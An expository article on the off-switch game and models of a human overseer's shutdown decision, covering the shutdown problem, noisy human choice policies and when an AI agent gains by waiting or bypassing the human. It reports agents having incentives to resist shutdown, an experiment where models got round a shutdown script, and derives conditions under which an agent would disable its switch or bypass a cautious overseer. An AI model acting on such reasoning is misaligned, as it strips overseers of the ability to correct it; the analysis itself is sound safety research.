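# When a human should switch off an AI agent: models of the overseer's shutdown decision

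## The off-switch game and the human's choice in it

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a person who supervises an AI system and can turn it off. The system, called the agent, has one possible action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016; published in conference proceedings in 2017) to study when an agent has a reason to leave its off-switch alone. They found that this depends on the human. An agent that works for her does better by waiting if she tends to stop actions that would harm her and allow actions that would help, but not if her decisions are unrelated to the merits of the action.

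### The shutdown problem

The game was a reply to the shutdown problem, which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had posed a year earlier in *Corrigibility* (2015). They imagined an agent with a shutdown button that maximises a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number according to how good it is. For almost any utility function, the agent can score higher by continuing to run, so it has an incentive to keep its programmers from pressing the button. Soares and colleagues tried adding a reward for shutting down. Too small a reward leaves the incentive in place, and too large a reward gives the agent a reason to provoke a press, by deliberately doing harm if necessary. A reward that exactly offsets what the agent loses by stopping makes it indifferent to shutdown, but then it will not give up even a little utility to ensure that the machines it builds also stop on command.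 In this model, a press is an event whose probability does not depend on whether the agent was about to do something bad. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, a human decides whether to press based on what the agent's action is worth to her, and the agent can learn from her decision.

Later statements of the shutdown problem still cover only the agent's behaviour. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing a press, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage one. He also doubts that existing evidence shows the problem to be hard in the cases that matter most. In the main experiment he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues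 gave thirteen leading AI models a set of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models got round the script between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Researchers at DeepMind later removed the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. A script, rather than a person, carried out the shutdown in Schlatter's experiment, so the result is evidence of how agents respond to a switch but doesn't settle when a human should press it.

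### Rules, payoffs and knowledge

The agent moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human (for example, by disabling the switch), or it can wait. The human has a choice only if the agent waits. She can then allow the action, which the agent carries out as announced, or press the switch. Let U be the utility of the action, meaning how good it would be for her. The payoffs are as follows.

| The agent's move | The human presses | The human allows |
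|---|---|---|
| Wait for the human | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Each cell holds one number because both players receive the same payoff. If the agent acts at once or switches itself off, both columns hold the same number, since the human's choice can't change the result.

In the off-switch game, the agent chooses whether the human has a working switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that the aim was to understand the agent's incentive to bypass oversight, and that a model can capture this incentive only if it includes an option without oversight.

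Switching off is assigned a payoff of zero by convention. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change how they compare, so U measures how much better or worse the action is than stopping. Stopping can still do harm. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent constructing a building, which could endanger people nearby if it suddenly let go of its heavy machinery. Suppose the human's payoff is −15 if the agent stops abruptly and −10 if it finishes a faulty job. Then U is 5, and she does better to let it finish.

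The human knows U when she decides, but she cannot write down her preferences correctly and hand them to the agent. If she could, there would be much less need for the game. The agent knows only how probable each value of U is, and it can work out how likely she is to allow an action of any given utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even an agent that knew her preferences exactly could lack some fact about the world that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. They informally describe her as making only a "somewhat informed choice", but their formal model assumes more, because her decision there depends on U itself.

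The off-switch game deliberately leaves out much else. It has one round and one human, who never ignores a request. The agent can disable the switch without penalty, and its only source of further information about U is the human's decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a later model in which the human chooses whether to oversee the agent, contains the off-switch game as the special case in which she always oversees it.

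### The shutdown policy

An agent that does not know U can compare its options by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of 10 or −4 has an expected utility of 3. The proposed action's expected utility under the agent's belief is E[U].

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the human by a function, her shutdown policy π(U), which gives the probability that she allows an action of utility U. The probability that she presses the switch is 1 − π(U). In principle π can be any function with values from 0 to 1, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats it in that generality; values between the two extremes can represent a human who sometimes errs. The rational policy uses only the extremes:

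π(U) = 1 if U ≥ 0, and π(U) = 0 if U < 0.

The human allows an action if its payoff U is at least 0, the payoff from stopping, and presses the switch otherwise. When U is exactly 0, the two choices are equally good, and by convention in the formula she allows the action. No other policy can give her a higher payoff, because this one gives her the larger of U and 0 for every value of U.

### Russell's hotel example

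Stuart Russell, one of the game's four authors, gives an example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and Neth (2025) retells it in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An AI assistant could book the human into an expensive hotel. It doesn't know how much she would like that, so it treats every value of U between −40 and +60 as equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint of the range, and doing nothing has a utility of 0, so the agent would book if it had no way to ask her.

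If the agent asks first, a rational human allows the booking when U is between 0 and 60. The agent gives this a probability of 0.6, and U averages 30 within that range. With probability 0.4 she presses the switch and the payoff is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once. The whole gain comes from the cases in which she presses the switch. U averages −20 in those cases, so preventing those bookings raises the expected payoff by 0.4 × 20 = 8.

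Her answer also changes what the agent should believe. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of a hypothesis, called the posterior, by dividing the probability that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true by the probability of the evidence. Before she answers, the probability that the hotel is worth more than 30 to her is 0.3. A rational human allows every such booking, and she allows bookings with probability 0.6 overall, so her permission raises this probability to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, while pressing the off switch lowers it to zero.

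A more confident agent still gains from asking, but it gains less. Neth shifts the range to −10 to 90, so the agent is 90 per cent sure she wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human follows the rational policy, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

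The proof also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real systems would meet the second condition, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general. An agent that gives some probability to updating wrongly can sometimes rationally turn down free information. That would weaken its reason to wait for the human's decision, even if the human never makes a mistake.

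### A human who presses at random

The rational policy gives the agent a reason to wait because it depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues bring this out by comparing the human with lightning, which can also shut a machine down but pays no regard to what the machine was about to do. Suppose that the human allows the action with a fixed probability p, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth

p × E[U] + (1 − p) × 0.

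The value of waiting is a weighted average of what the agent would get by acting and what it would get by stopping, so waiting can at best tie with the better option. They tie if E[U] is zero, or if the human is certain to do what the agent would have chosen anyway.

In the hotel example, waiting is worth 5 if the human decides by tossing a coin, while booking at once is worth 10. A human who presses at random 40 per cent of the time is a more instructive case, because the agent expects the rational human to press exactly that often. Waiting for the random presser is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and waiting for the rational human is worth 18. The difference of 12 comes solely from which bookings they stop. Waiting for a human who approves everything is worth 10, the same as not asking, so she is no better as a source of guidance.

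How often a human uses the switch is therefore weak evidence of whether her oversight is worth having. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell named two conditions for the agent's incentive: the agent must be unsure whether its action is good, and the human must be more likely to press the switch when that action is worse than switching off.

### Two readings of "the agent's utility"

In writing on shutdown, "the agent's utility" can mean either how much good the agent's action would do the human or the goal that the agent pursues. Soares and colleagues write U for the function that the agent maximises and U* for a different goal that its programmers meant it to have, whereas in the off-switch game U is the worth of the action to the human. An action could serve the agent's own goal very well even though the human would want to prevent it.

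The game rules this out by assuming that the human and the agent share a payoff, the human's utility. The agent can be mistaken about what is good for her, but it cannot pursue a different goal. A proposal with a negative U is therefore always an honest error, which the agent would want corrected if it knew what she knows. This is why the policy π(U) needs no separate term for the agent's motives.

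Soares and colleagues had considered agents that are uncertain about their utility function and thought such uncertainty unlikely to be enough. Their example is an agent whose task is to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. Unsure what satisfies people, it would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain only about how to pursue a goal that is itself wrong. The off-switch game avoids this problem only because its agent is uncertain about the human's actual utility and treats her pressing the switch as evidence about it. Other models separate the human's utility from the agent's. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which examines cooperative games of this kind, has one reward function for the human and others for the system, which has a 10 per cent chance of running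 on a faulty one. In *The Oversight Game*, the agent's incentive to permit oversight comes from a learned reward structure rather than from doubt about what the human wants.

### A policy as advice and as description

The formula for the rational policy can be read as advice to the human or as a prediction of what she will do. The advice is hard to fault if she knows U and can only allow or stop the agent. Whether people actually follow the formula is an empirical question, and their failing to do so would not make it worse advice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use policies as predictions. Their human "can be described as" acting, at least probabilistically, in accordance with a utility function, and the agent bases its calculation on what it expects her to do, whether or not she ought to do it.

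In the hotel example, we can calculate how much is lost when the human doesn't always press the switch when she should. Suppose she is too polite to refuse a booking unless its value to her, U, is below −20. She should press the switch whenever U is negative, but she allows every booking from −20 to 60. The agent gives that range a probability of 0.8, and U averages 20 within it, so the expected value of waiting for her decision is 16. This is 2 less than if she refused every booking with a negative U, but the agent still does better by waiting than by booking at once.

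When the human is less capable, it can be better for the agent not to offer an off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. If something is wrong with the car's driving, it might well be best to stop, but a toddler would struggle to understand the problem, let alone respond properly. The researchers conclude that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off-switch.

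## From a fixed rule to a probability of pressing

The polite hotel guest makes predictable mistakes because her cut-off never changes. Real people may be less consistent, approving a proposal one day and stopping an identical one the next. Researchers have proposed several formulas for such a person's shutdown policy π(U). The choice of formula matters most when an action would do great harm, because the formulas then give very different probabilities that the human will allow it.

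### The logistic policy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" human, who allows an action of utility U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

This S-shaped curve passes through 1/2 at U = 0 and approaches 1 for very good actions and 0 for very bad ones. A larger noise parameter β makes the change more gradual. She makes the better choice 73 per cent of the time when U is β away from zero in either direction, 95 per cent at 3β and 99.3 per cent at 5β.

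As β shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches the rational policy's step. As β grows, any given U becomes small by comparison, and her probability of allowing a proposal approaches one half whatever the proposal is worth, as it is for the human who tosses a coin.

The odds of a mistake (the probability of the worse choice divided by that of the better one) are exp(−|U|/β), so they fall by a factor of about 2.7 each time the amount at stake, |U|, increases by β. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accordingly describe a person who occasionally makes the wrong decision in "unimportant" situations. They call this a very simple kind of suboptimality and acknowledge that human decision-making is hard to model.

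The exponent U/β must be a pure number, so β has the same units as U. Suppose that β is 2 when we measure utility in hundreds of dollars. If we switch to dollars, every U becomes a hundred times larger, and β must become 200 to describe the same person. So we can't judge her reliability from β without knowing the size of the decisions she faces. With β = 2, she is almost always right if proposals are worth 50 or −50 to her, but she is right only 62 per cent of the time if they are worth 1 or −1. We can infer only the ratio U/β from her choices, since a person who cares twice as much and is twice as noisy would choose the same way. To estimate β itself, we need a separate measure of the stakes, such as money.

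### Noise in the comparison

We can derive such a curve by supposing that the human misjudges how good each option is. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, and economists later adopted it as the random utility model. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) surveys its history. In the off-switch game, the human would perceive the action's utility as U + e₁ and the utility of switching off, which is actually 0, as e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are errors. She chooses whichever option looks better, so she allows the action if U + e₁ > e₂, or equivalently e₂ − e₁ < U. The shape of π(U) therefore depends entirely on how the errors are distributed.

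Thurstone considered normally distributed errors. If they are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their difference is also normal, with standard deviation σ√2. The result is the probit policy,

π(U) = Φ(U / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Like β, σ has the units of utility, and the policy has the same limits: the rational rule as σ shrinks to zero and a coin toss as it grows.

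Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, use the probit policy in a version of the game in which the human first sends the agent a set of her preferences. Their example is a cook whose AI system suggests a new risotto recipe. She compares it with the best recipe she already knows, so U is the difference in taste between the two, and she may pick the worse one if the difference is small. (Their general formula leaves out the √2, but their proofs include it.)

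The logistic policy requires errors with a different distribution, in which the probability that an error is below y is exp(−exp(−y/β)). McFadden called this the Weibull distribution; statisticians now usually call it the Gumbel or extreme-value distribution. The derivation is short. Take β = 1 and let t = exp(−e₁). For a given t, the human allows the action with probability exp(−t × exp(−U)). The variable t has density exp(−t), so averaging over it gives

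π(U) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t × (1 + exp(−U))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−U)).

McFadden showed that, for choices among any number of options, independent errors with a common distribution produce the logistic form if and only if that distribution is the Gumbel. Later work cites his *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, first circulated as a 1972 working paper, for the proof. Matějka and McKay write in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why human errors should follow this distribution.

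With only two options, any distribution for the difference between the errors yields a policy. McFadden lists two more that statisticians have used. The Cauchy distribution, in which very large errors are fairly common, gives

π(U) = 1/2 + arctan(U/c) / 180°,

where c sets the spread. A uniform distribution gives a straight line that reaches 0 and 1 at finite values of U, so that beyond a certain point the human never errs.

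McFadden also points out that a person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed utility functions, from which an experimenter samples at random. A value of π(U) = 0.9 might therefore mean either that one human allows the action nine times in ten or that nine humans in ten always allow it. In the second case, the tenth human makes no mistake by pressing the switch, because the action is bad for her. Someone who fits β to the decisions of many overseers could misread their disagreement about what is good as carelessness.

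### Luce's choice rule

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at the logistic form without assuming any errors, in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. He assumed that the relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options become available. It follows that each option has a positive "strength", and that the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. If the strength of an option is exp(utility/β), then allowing has strength exp(U/β) and pressing has strength exp(0) = 1. The probability of allowing is

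exp(U/β) / (exp(U/β) + 1),

which is the logistic policy in another form. But Luce's assumption guarantees only that the strengths exist. That they grow exponentially with the real worth of the outcome is a further assumption, and it is the one that makes very harmful mistakes rare.

Luce's rule also gives odd results when two options are alike, as the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose an action has U = 0, so the human allows it half the time, and someone adds a second off-switch that does exactly the same as the first. All three options now have equal strength, so the probability that she allows the action falls to one third, even though the action hasn't changed. It would be more natural for her to still allow the action half the time and divide her presses between the two switches. The standard off-switch game has only one switch, so the problem doesn't arise there,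 but it would in a model with several ways for the human to stop the agent.

### The cost of attention

Matějka and McKay derive a modified logistic policy by modelling a human who makes the best use of limited attention. Unlike the human in the original off-switch game, she does not know U when the agent makes its proposal. She starts with a belief about how good each option is and can learn more before she chooses. Learning lowers her payoff by λ multiplied by the expected fall in her uncertainty, measured by entropy. This penalty is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she expects to ask, and she can ask any questions she likes.

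For a choice between allowing and pressing, their general formula becomes

π(U) = q × exp(U/λ) / (q × exp(U/λ) + 1 − q),

where q is the probability that she allows a proposal before she has learned anything about this one. We can rewrite this as a logistic policy with β = λ and with U + α in place of U, where α = λ × ln(q/(1 − q)). She behaves as if every proposal were worth α more than it is. If her initial belief treats gains and losses of the same size as equally likely, q is 1/2, α is zero and the ordinary logistic policy returns. The formula also gives two identical off-switches the same total probability as one, so it escapes Debreu's objection.

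The value of q is part of her best strategy, and we can calculate it from her initial belief. Suppose λ = 2 and every proposal is worth either 10 or −10.

| Share of proposals that are good | Probability that she allows a bad one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 67% |
| More than 99.3% | 100% |

When 90 per cent of proposals are good, α is about 4.5, and a harmful action gets through nine times as often as under the ordinary logistic policy. When 99 per cent are good, α is about 11.4, so an action worth −10 looks slightly attractive to her. Above 99.3 per cent, checking takes more effort than it is worth, and she approves everything unread. She reasons correctly in each case, given the effort of paying attention, but her decisions depend on how often proposals are good. So if we measure β when half of the proposals are bad, we can't use that value for an agent whose proposals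 are nearly always good.

### A fixed chance of error

Tobias Wängberg and colleagues take a different approach in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. Their p-rational human makes the better choice with probability p:

π(U) = p if U ≥ 0, and π(U) = 1 − p if U < 0.

The human is rational if p = 1 and chooses at random if p = 1/2. Since p is a probability, it has no units and doesn't change if we measure utility on another scale. A human with p = 0.9 lets through one in ten harmful actions, however small or large the harm to her.

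Standard game theory assumes that players maximise a utility function, but someone who sometimes chooses the worse option doesn't appear to do so. Wängberg and colleagues therefore prove that a p-rational human is equivalent to a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed. With two options, choosing the worse one minimises utility u, which is the same as maximising −u. We can therefore model the human as a player who randomly receives the utility function u with probability p or −u with probability 1 − p, and then makes the best choice according to that function. The proof depends on there being only two options. With a third, a mistaken human might choose the middle one, whereas a player with utility −u would always choose the worst.

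Benavoli and colleagues find it counterintuitive to model an irrational human as someone who minimises her utility. They are surely right about the psychology. A person who misreads a request is not trying to hurt herself, but reversing her utility means that she prefers harmful actions, and the most harmful ones most strongly. The reversal also treats an honest mistake as a conflict. The human and agent share a payoff in the off-switch game, but in the branches where her utility is reversed, Wängberg and colleagues model them as opponents in a zero-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses.

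The objection is weaker against the p-rational policy itself. In a single decision between two options, the reversed player presses the switch exactly as often as the human who errs, so one can use the formula for π(U) without mentioning reversed utilities. Whether a constant p describes people well remains an open question.

Wängberg and colleagues call p-rationality a general model because any irrationality can be described as some probability of choosing the worse option. That is true if p may vary with U. The logistic human, for instance, makes the better choice with probability 1/(1 + exp(−|U|/β)). In their calculations, Wängberg and colleagues use one value of p for good actions and another for bad ones, which is useful if a human rarely blocks good actions but often fails to block bad ones. They then multiply each probability by the average utility of the actions in that group. This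 is accurate only if, within each group, mistakes are no more common for small utilities than for large ones.

Suppose that half of all harmful proposals are worth −1 and the other half −19, an average of −10. A logistic human with β = 2 allows 38 per cent of the mild ones and about one in 13,000 of the severe ones, or 19 per cent overall. Multiplying 19 per cent by the average loss of 10 gives an expected loss of 1.9 per harmful proposal. The true figure is 0.19, because nearly all the harmful proposals she allows are mild.

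### Differences too small to rank

A human might also be unable to tell two options apart unless one is better by more than some margin m. Under this band rule, she allows the action if U > m, presses the switch if U < −m, and otherwise cannot rank them.

The idea goes back to Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. Economists usually assume that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C. Luce observed that this fails if people cannot notice small differences. With a margin of 4, a human cannot rank outcomes worth 0 and 3, or 3 and 6, but she prefers 6 to 0. Luce gave axioms for preferences of this kind and showed that the axioms are substantially equivalent to a utility function combined with a just noticeable difference.

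The band rule leaves π(U) undefined inside the band. Benavoli and colleagues treat the human as choosing both options there. Her payoff is then a pair of numbers, one for each option, and they subtract a small penalty from both because her answer was imprecise. To get a probability, we have to add a rule for doubtful cases. If she tosses a coin, π(U) is 1/2 throughout the band. If she presses whenever she is in doubt, she never allows a harmful action but also blocks some mildly good ones. If she allows whenever she is in doubt, she may accept any harm up to m. The polite hotel guest does this, with a margin of 20.

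### Mistakes that do great harm

The policies differ most clearly when an action is very bad. The expected loss from a harmful action is the probability that the human allows it multiplied by the harm it would do. At U = −10, the logistic human with β = 2 allows the action 0.7 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of about 0.07. The p-rational human with p = 0.9 allows it 10 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 1.

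The table below adds the other policies. The parameters of the probit, Cauchy and uniform curves make them about as steep at U = 0 as the logistic curve with β = 2. The human with a band tosses a coin when she is in doubt.

| Policy | Allows U = −1 | Allows U = −10 | Expected loss at −10 | Expected loss at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 2 | 38% | 0.7% | 0.07 | almost 0 |
| Probit, σ√2 = 3.2 | 38% | 0.09% | 0.009 | almost 0 |
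| Cauchy, c = 2.5 | 38% | 8% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Uniform, from −4 to 4 | 38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p-rational, p = 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Band, m = 4 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At U = −1 the p-rational human is the safest of the six. She and the logistic human are equally reliable when U is about −4.4, and for worse actions she is the more dangerous of the two. Her expected loss grows in proportion to the harm, while the logistic human's never exceeds about 0.28β, however bad the action. With β = 2, the logistic human's expected loss peaks at 0.56, for actions worth about −2.6, and then falls rapidly towards zero as actions get worse. An analyst who assumes the logistic policy therefore also assumes that catastrophic proposals add almost nothing to the expected loss from human error.

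Evidence from minor decisions would do little to test that assumption. The logistic, probit, Cauchy and uniform curves agree to within half a percentage point at U = −1, but at U = −10 their predicted error rates range from zero to one in thirteen. The logistic and probit curves look almost identical on a graph, yet at U = −20 the logistic human allows about one harmful action in 22,000 and the probit human about one in five billion. Nobody could check such figures by watching a person make decisions, so they come from the choice of formula.

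### Whether errors become rarer as the stakes rise

We can expect a human to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, for two reasons. First, if her errors in judging utility have a fixed typical size, they will seldom reverse the order of two options whose utilities are far apart. Second, she may take more care. In Matějka and McKay's model, multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as cutting the cost of information to a tenth, so she learns more before deciding and is more likely to choose well.

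The second reason depends on her having attention to spare. Matějka and McKay contrast their model with an earlier one by the economist Christopher Sims, in which a person can process only a fixed amount of information. Such a person can't look harder when the stakes rise. If all the payoffs grow tenfold, her best strategy and error rate stay the same, but each mistake loses her ten times as much. An overseer with a fixed number of minutes for each request is in roughly this position.

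Some mistakes have little to do with how much the options differ in utility. Wängberg and colleagues give the example of stock trades that take milliseconds, too fast for a person to process the data however much money is at stake. Benavoli and colleagues mention chess players who move at random when short of time. They model such limits by adding noise to utilities, but that noise stops mattering when the difference in utility is large. A large difference doesn't make a random move any more likely to be right.

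The logistic policy also fits the toddler in the autonomous car poorly, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it, with a high β, to represent her. If β is 50, her choice is plausibly close to random at U = −10. But for a fault serious enough that U = −500, she would fail to stop the car only once in 22,000 times. A small child doesn't judge driving better when the fault is worse, so a p-rational human with p just above 1/2 is a more believable model of her.

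None of these three groups tests its policy on people, so their disagreement is about which assumptions are plausible. Wängberg and colleagues call the logistic form typically unrealistic, but they offer no evidence that a constant p is more accurate. The two forms may well describe different kinds of mistake. The logistic and probit policies suit a human who understands the proposal and must weigh it, while the p-rational policy suits one who misreads the request or presses the wrong button.

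A single person can make both kinds of mistake, and then the rare slips may matter more than the noise. Suppose the human approves 1 per cent of requests without reading them and otherwise follows the logistic policy with β = 2. At U = −1, the slips hardly change her error rate, which stays at about 38 per cent. At U = −10, they raise her expected loss from 0.07 to 0.17. At U = −100, her expected loss is 1, almost all of it from the requests she didn't read.

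## How the human's policy changes what the agent does

An agent that can predict the human's mistakes can take them into account when deciding whether to consult her. It may consult a careful human but not a careless one, and it may stop consulting the same human once it becomes more confident about an action. It consults her when it expects more utility from waiting for her decision than from acting without her.

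### The value of waiting

If the agent waits, the human allows an action of utility U with probability π(U), and otherwise the payoff is 0. Averaged over the agent's belief about U, waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. Without her, the agent would get E[U] by acting at once or 0 by switching itself off, and it would choose the larger. The value of waiting is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

If Δ is positive, the agent waits. If Δ is negative, it acts at once when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative.

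Suppose E[U] is positive, so that the agent would act if it could not ask. Then we can rewrite the formula as

Δ = −E[(1 − π(U))U] = −Pr(press) × E[U | press],

where E[U | press] is the action's expected utility given that the human has pressed the switch. If E[U] is negative, the same step gives Δ = Pr(allow) × E[U | allow]. So an agent that is inclined to act gains by waiting only if a press would convince it that the action was bad. In Russell's hotel example, Δ is 8, all of it from the bookings that the human stops.

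With a rational human, Δ is never negative. Her policy makes π(U)U the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the agent would otherwise have acted, Δ is the expected harm she prevents, and if it would otherwise have stopped, Δ is the expected benefit it would have missed. Δ is positive in both cases whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

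An agent that is certain of U has nothing to gain. Suppose it is sure that U equals u. Then

Δ = −(1 − π(u)) × u if u > 0, and Δ = π(u) × u if u < 0.

Neither expression can be positive. Both are zero if the human is sure to choose correctly, and any chance of a mistake makes them negative. An agent that is certain an action is worth 10 expects to lose 1 by waiting for a p-rational human with p = 0.9, and about 0.07 by waiting for a logistic human with β = 2. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the right conclusion, but their printed formula has the two cases the wrong way round, which would make waiting look profitable with any human.)

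If the agent is certain that a booking is worth 10 when it is really worth −10, it does the same calculation and makes the booking. The game gives an agent a reason to keep its off-switch only if its doubts are in proportion to its real chance of being wrong.

### How reliable the human must be

The p-rational human shows how much error an agent will put up with. Let G = E[max(U, 0)] be the expected gain from the cases in which the action is good, and L = E[max(−U, 0)] the expected loss from those in which it is bad. Then E[U] = G − L and E|U| = G + L. She allows good actions with probability p and bad ones with probability 1 − p, so waiting is worth pG − (1 − p)L. If E[U] is positive, subtracting G − L gives

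Δ = pL − (1 − p)G.

The agent weighs the harm she would prevent, pL, against the good she would block, (1 − p)G. Waiting pays if

p > G / (G + L) = E[max(U, 0)] / E|U|.

If E[U] is negative, L takes the place of G in the numerator.

In the hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8, so the human must be right more than 69 per cent of the time. When the agent is 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel, with U between −10 and 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so she must be right more than 98.8 per cent of the time. The next table gives the threshold for an agent whose belief about U is normal with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ.

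| σ | Probability that the action is harmful | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 65% |
| 2 | 31% | 78% |
| 1 | 16% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 99.6% |

The threshold rises quickly because a confident agent expects the human to have many more chances to block a good action than to stop a bad one. At σ = 0.5, the agent gains nothing by asking a human who errs once in a hundred decisions.

The human may be better at allowing good actions than at stopping bad ones, or the reverse. If she allows good actions with probability p⁺ and stops bad ones with probability p⁻, an agent inclined to act prefers to wait when p⁻L > (1 − p⁺)G. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* covers this case, but the first term of its printed condition is wrong, and under that condition the agent would never prefer to act at once. The condition given here follows from the expected values in the paper's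 proof.

Under this condition, an agent can have more reason to bypass a cautious human than a permissive one, which is awkward for safety. The agent never loses by waiting for a human who never blocks a good action (p⁺ = 1). If she misses nine harmful actions in ten, it only gains less by waiting. But it may still bypass a human who stops every harmful action if she also blocks too many good ones. In the hotel example, the agent does better by not asking her once she refuses more than 44 per cent of the bookings she would have liked.

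### Normal beliefs

For other policies it helps to split Δ into a gain and a cost. Write μ for E[U]. The expected value of a product is the product of the expected values plus the covariance, so E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + Cov(U, π(U)). Subtracting the larger of μ and 0 gives

Δ = Cov(U, π(U)) − |μ| × Pr(correction).

A correction is a human decision that overrides the agent's best guess. When μ is positive, the human corrects the agent by pressing the switch, and when μ is negative, she corrects it by allowing the action.

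This holds for any belief. If the belief is normal with variance σ², we can simplify the covariance. The normal density f satisfies (u − μ)f(u) = −σ²f′(u). Substituting this and integrating by parts, we get

Cov(U, π(U)) = ∫(u − μ)π(u)f(u)du = −σ²∫π(u)f′(u)du = σ²∫π′(u)f(u)du.

The last integral is the average slope of the human's policy, so

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction),

which is the main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues about humans who err.

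The second term is what her interference would cost if it had nothing to do with the merits of the action, like a lightning strike. It grows with the agent's confidence in its own choice and with how often she overrides it. The first term is what the agent gains because her decisions do depend on U. It is large if the agent is very unsure (high σ²) and if her probability of allowing the action rises steeply over the values of U that the agent considers likely. (Where a policy jumps, we multiply the height of the jump by the density of U at that point. The jump at zero has height 1 for the rational human and 2p − 1 for the p-rational one.)

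For the logistic human, the slope is π(U)(1 − π(U))/β. It peaks at 1/(4β) when U is zero and falls close to zero within a few β on either side. An agent that is sure U is far from zero can predict what the human will do, so it learns little from watching her. A large β also lowers the slope, because her choice then depends little on U. In the example of the toddler in the autonomous car, β is high and the agent has little doubt about where it should drive.

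Under the probit policy, the gain from the human's judgement and the loss from her interference can be calculated exactly. Suppose the human has σ√2 = 3.2 and the agent's belief has mean μ = 1. If the belief's standard deviation is 2, the gain is 0.41 and the loss is 0.40, so the agent slightly prefers to wait. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the gain falls to 0.03 while the loss hardly changes, at 0.38, so the agent acts at once even though the human is as good a judge as before.

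If μ is zero, the loss disappears, and the agent is willing to wait for any human whose probability of allowing the action rises with U, even slightly. If that probability falls on average as U rises, as it would for someone who had confused the two buttons, Δ is not positive for any μ.

### What the agent learns from a press

A press can also affect what the agent does later. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out a general method for learning what people want from how they behave. The designer works out which options the person had and what the agent would have done under each. At an off-switch, the person can press it or do nothing. If she presses it, the agent does whatever it did up to that moment and then stays where it is. If she does nothing, it completes its plan. Her press is therefore a comparison between two courses of events, and the probability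 of pressing follows the logistic policy, with U as the difference in reward between finishing and stopping. (Their β is the inverse of the noise parameter used here, so a larger value means fewer errors.)

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(U | press) = (1 − π(U)) × P(U) / Pr(press).

Suppose U is either +2 or −2, each with probability 1/2. If β is 1, the human presses for 88 per cent of harmful actions and 12 per cent of good ones, so the probability that an action was harmful, given a press, is 88 per cent. If β is 4, that probability is only 62 per cent.

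An agent that assumes the wrong β will therefore infer too much or too little from what she does. If it assumes 1 when the true value is 4, it becomes overconfident, and further presses make this worse. After she has stopped the same action on three separate occasions, it is 99.8 per cent sure that the action is harmful, when it should be 82 per cent sure.

The opposite mistake, underestimating a reliable human, is more dangerous. Suppose the agent starts out 80 per cent sure that the action is good. If it assumes β is 1, a press lowers this to 35 per cent, so it agrees that it should stop. If it assumes β is 4, it remains 71 per cent sure and thinks the press was probably a slip. By the formula for Δ, the agent waits for the human's decision in the first case and acts at once in the second. An agent that underestimates a reliable human will therefore bypass her, and it won't receive the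 press that could have revealed its error.

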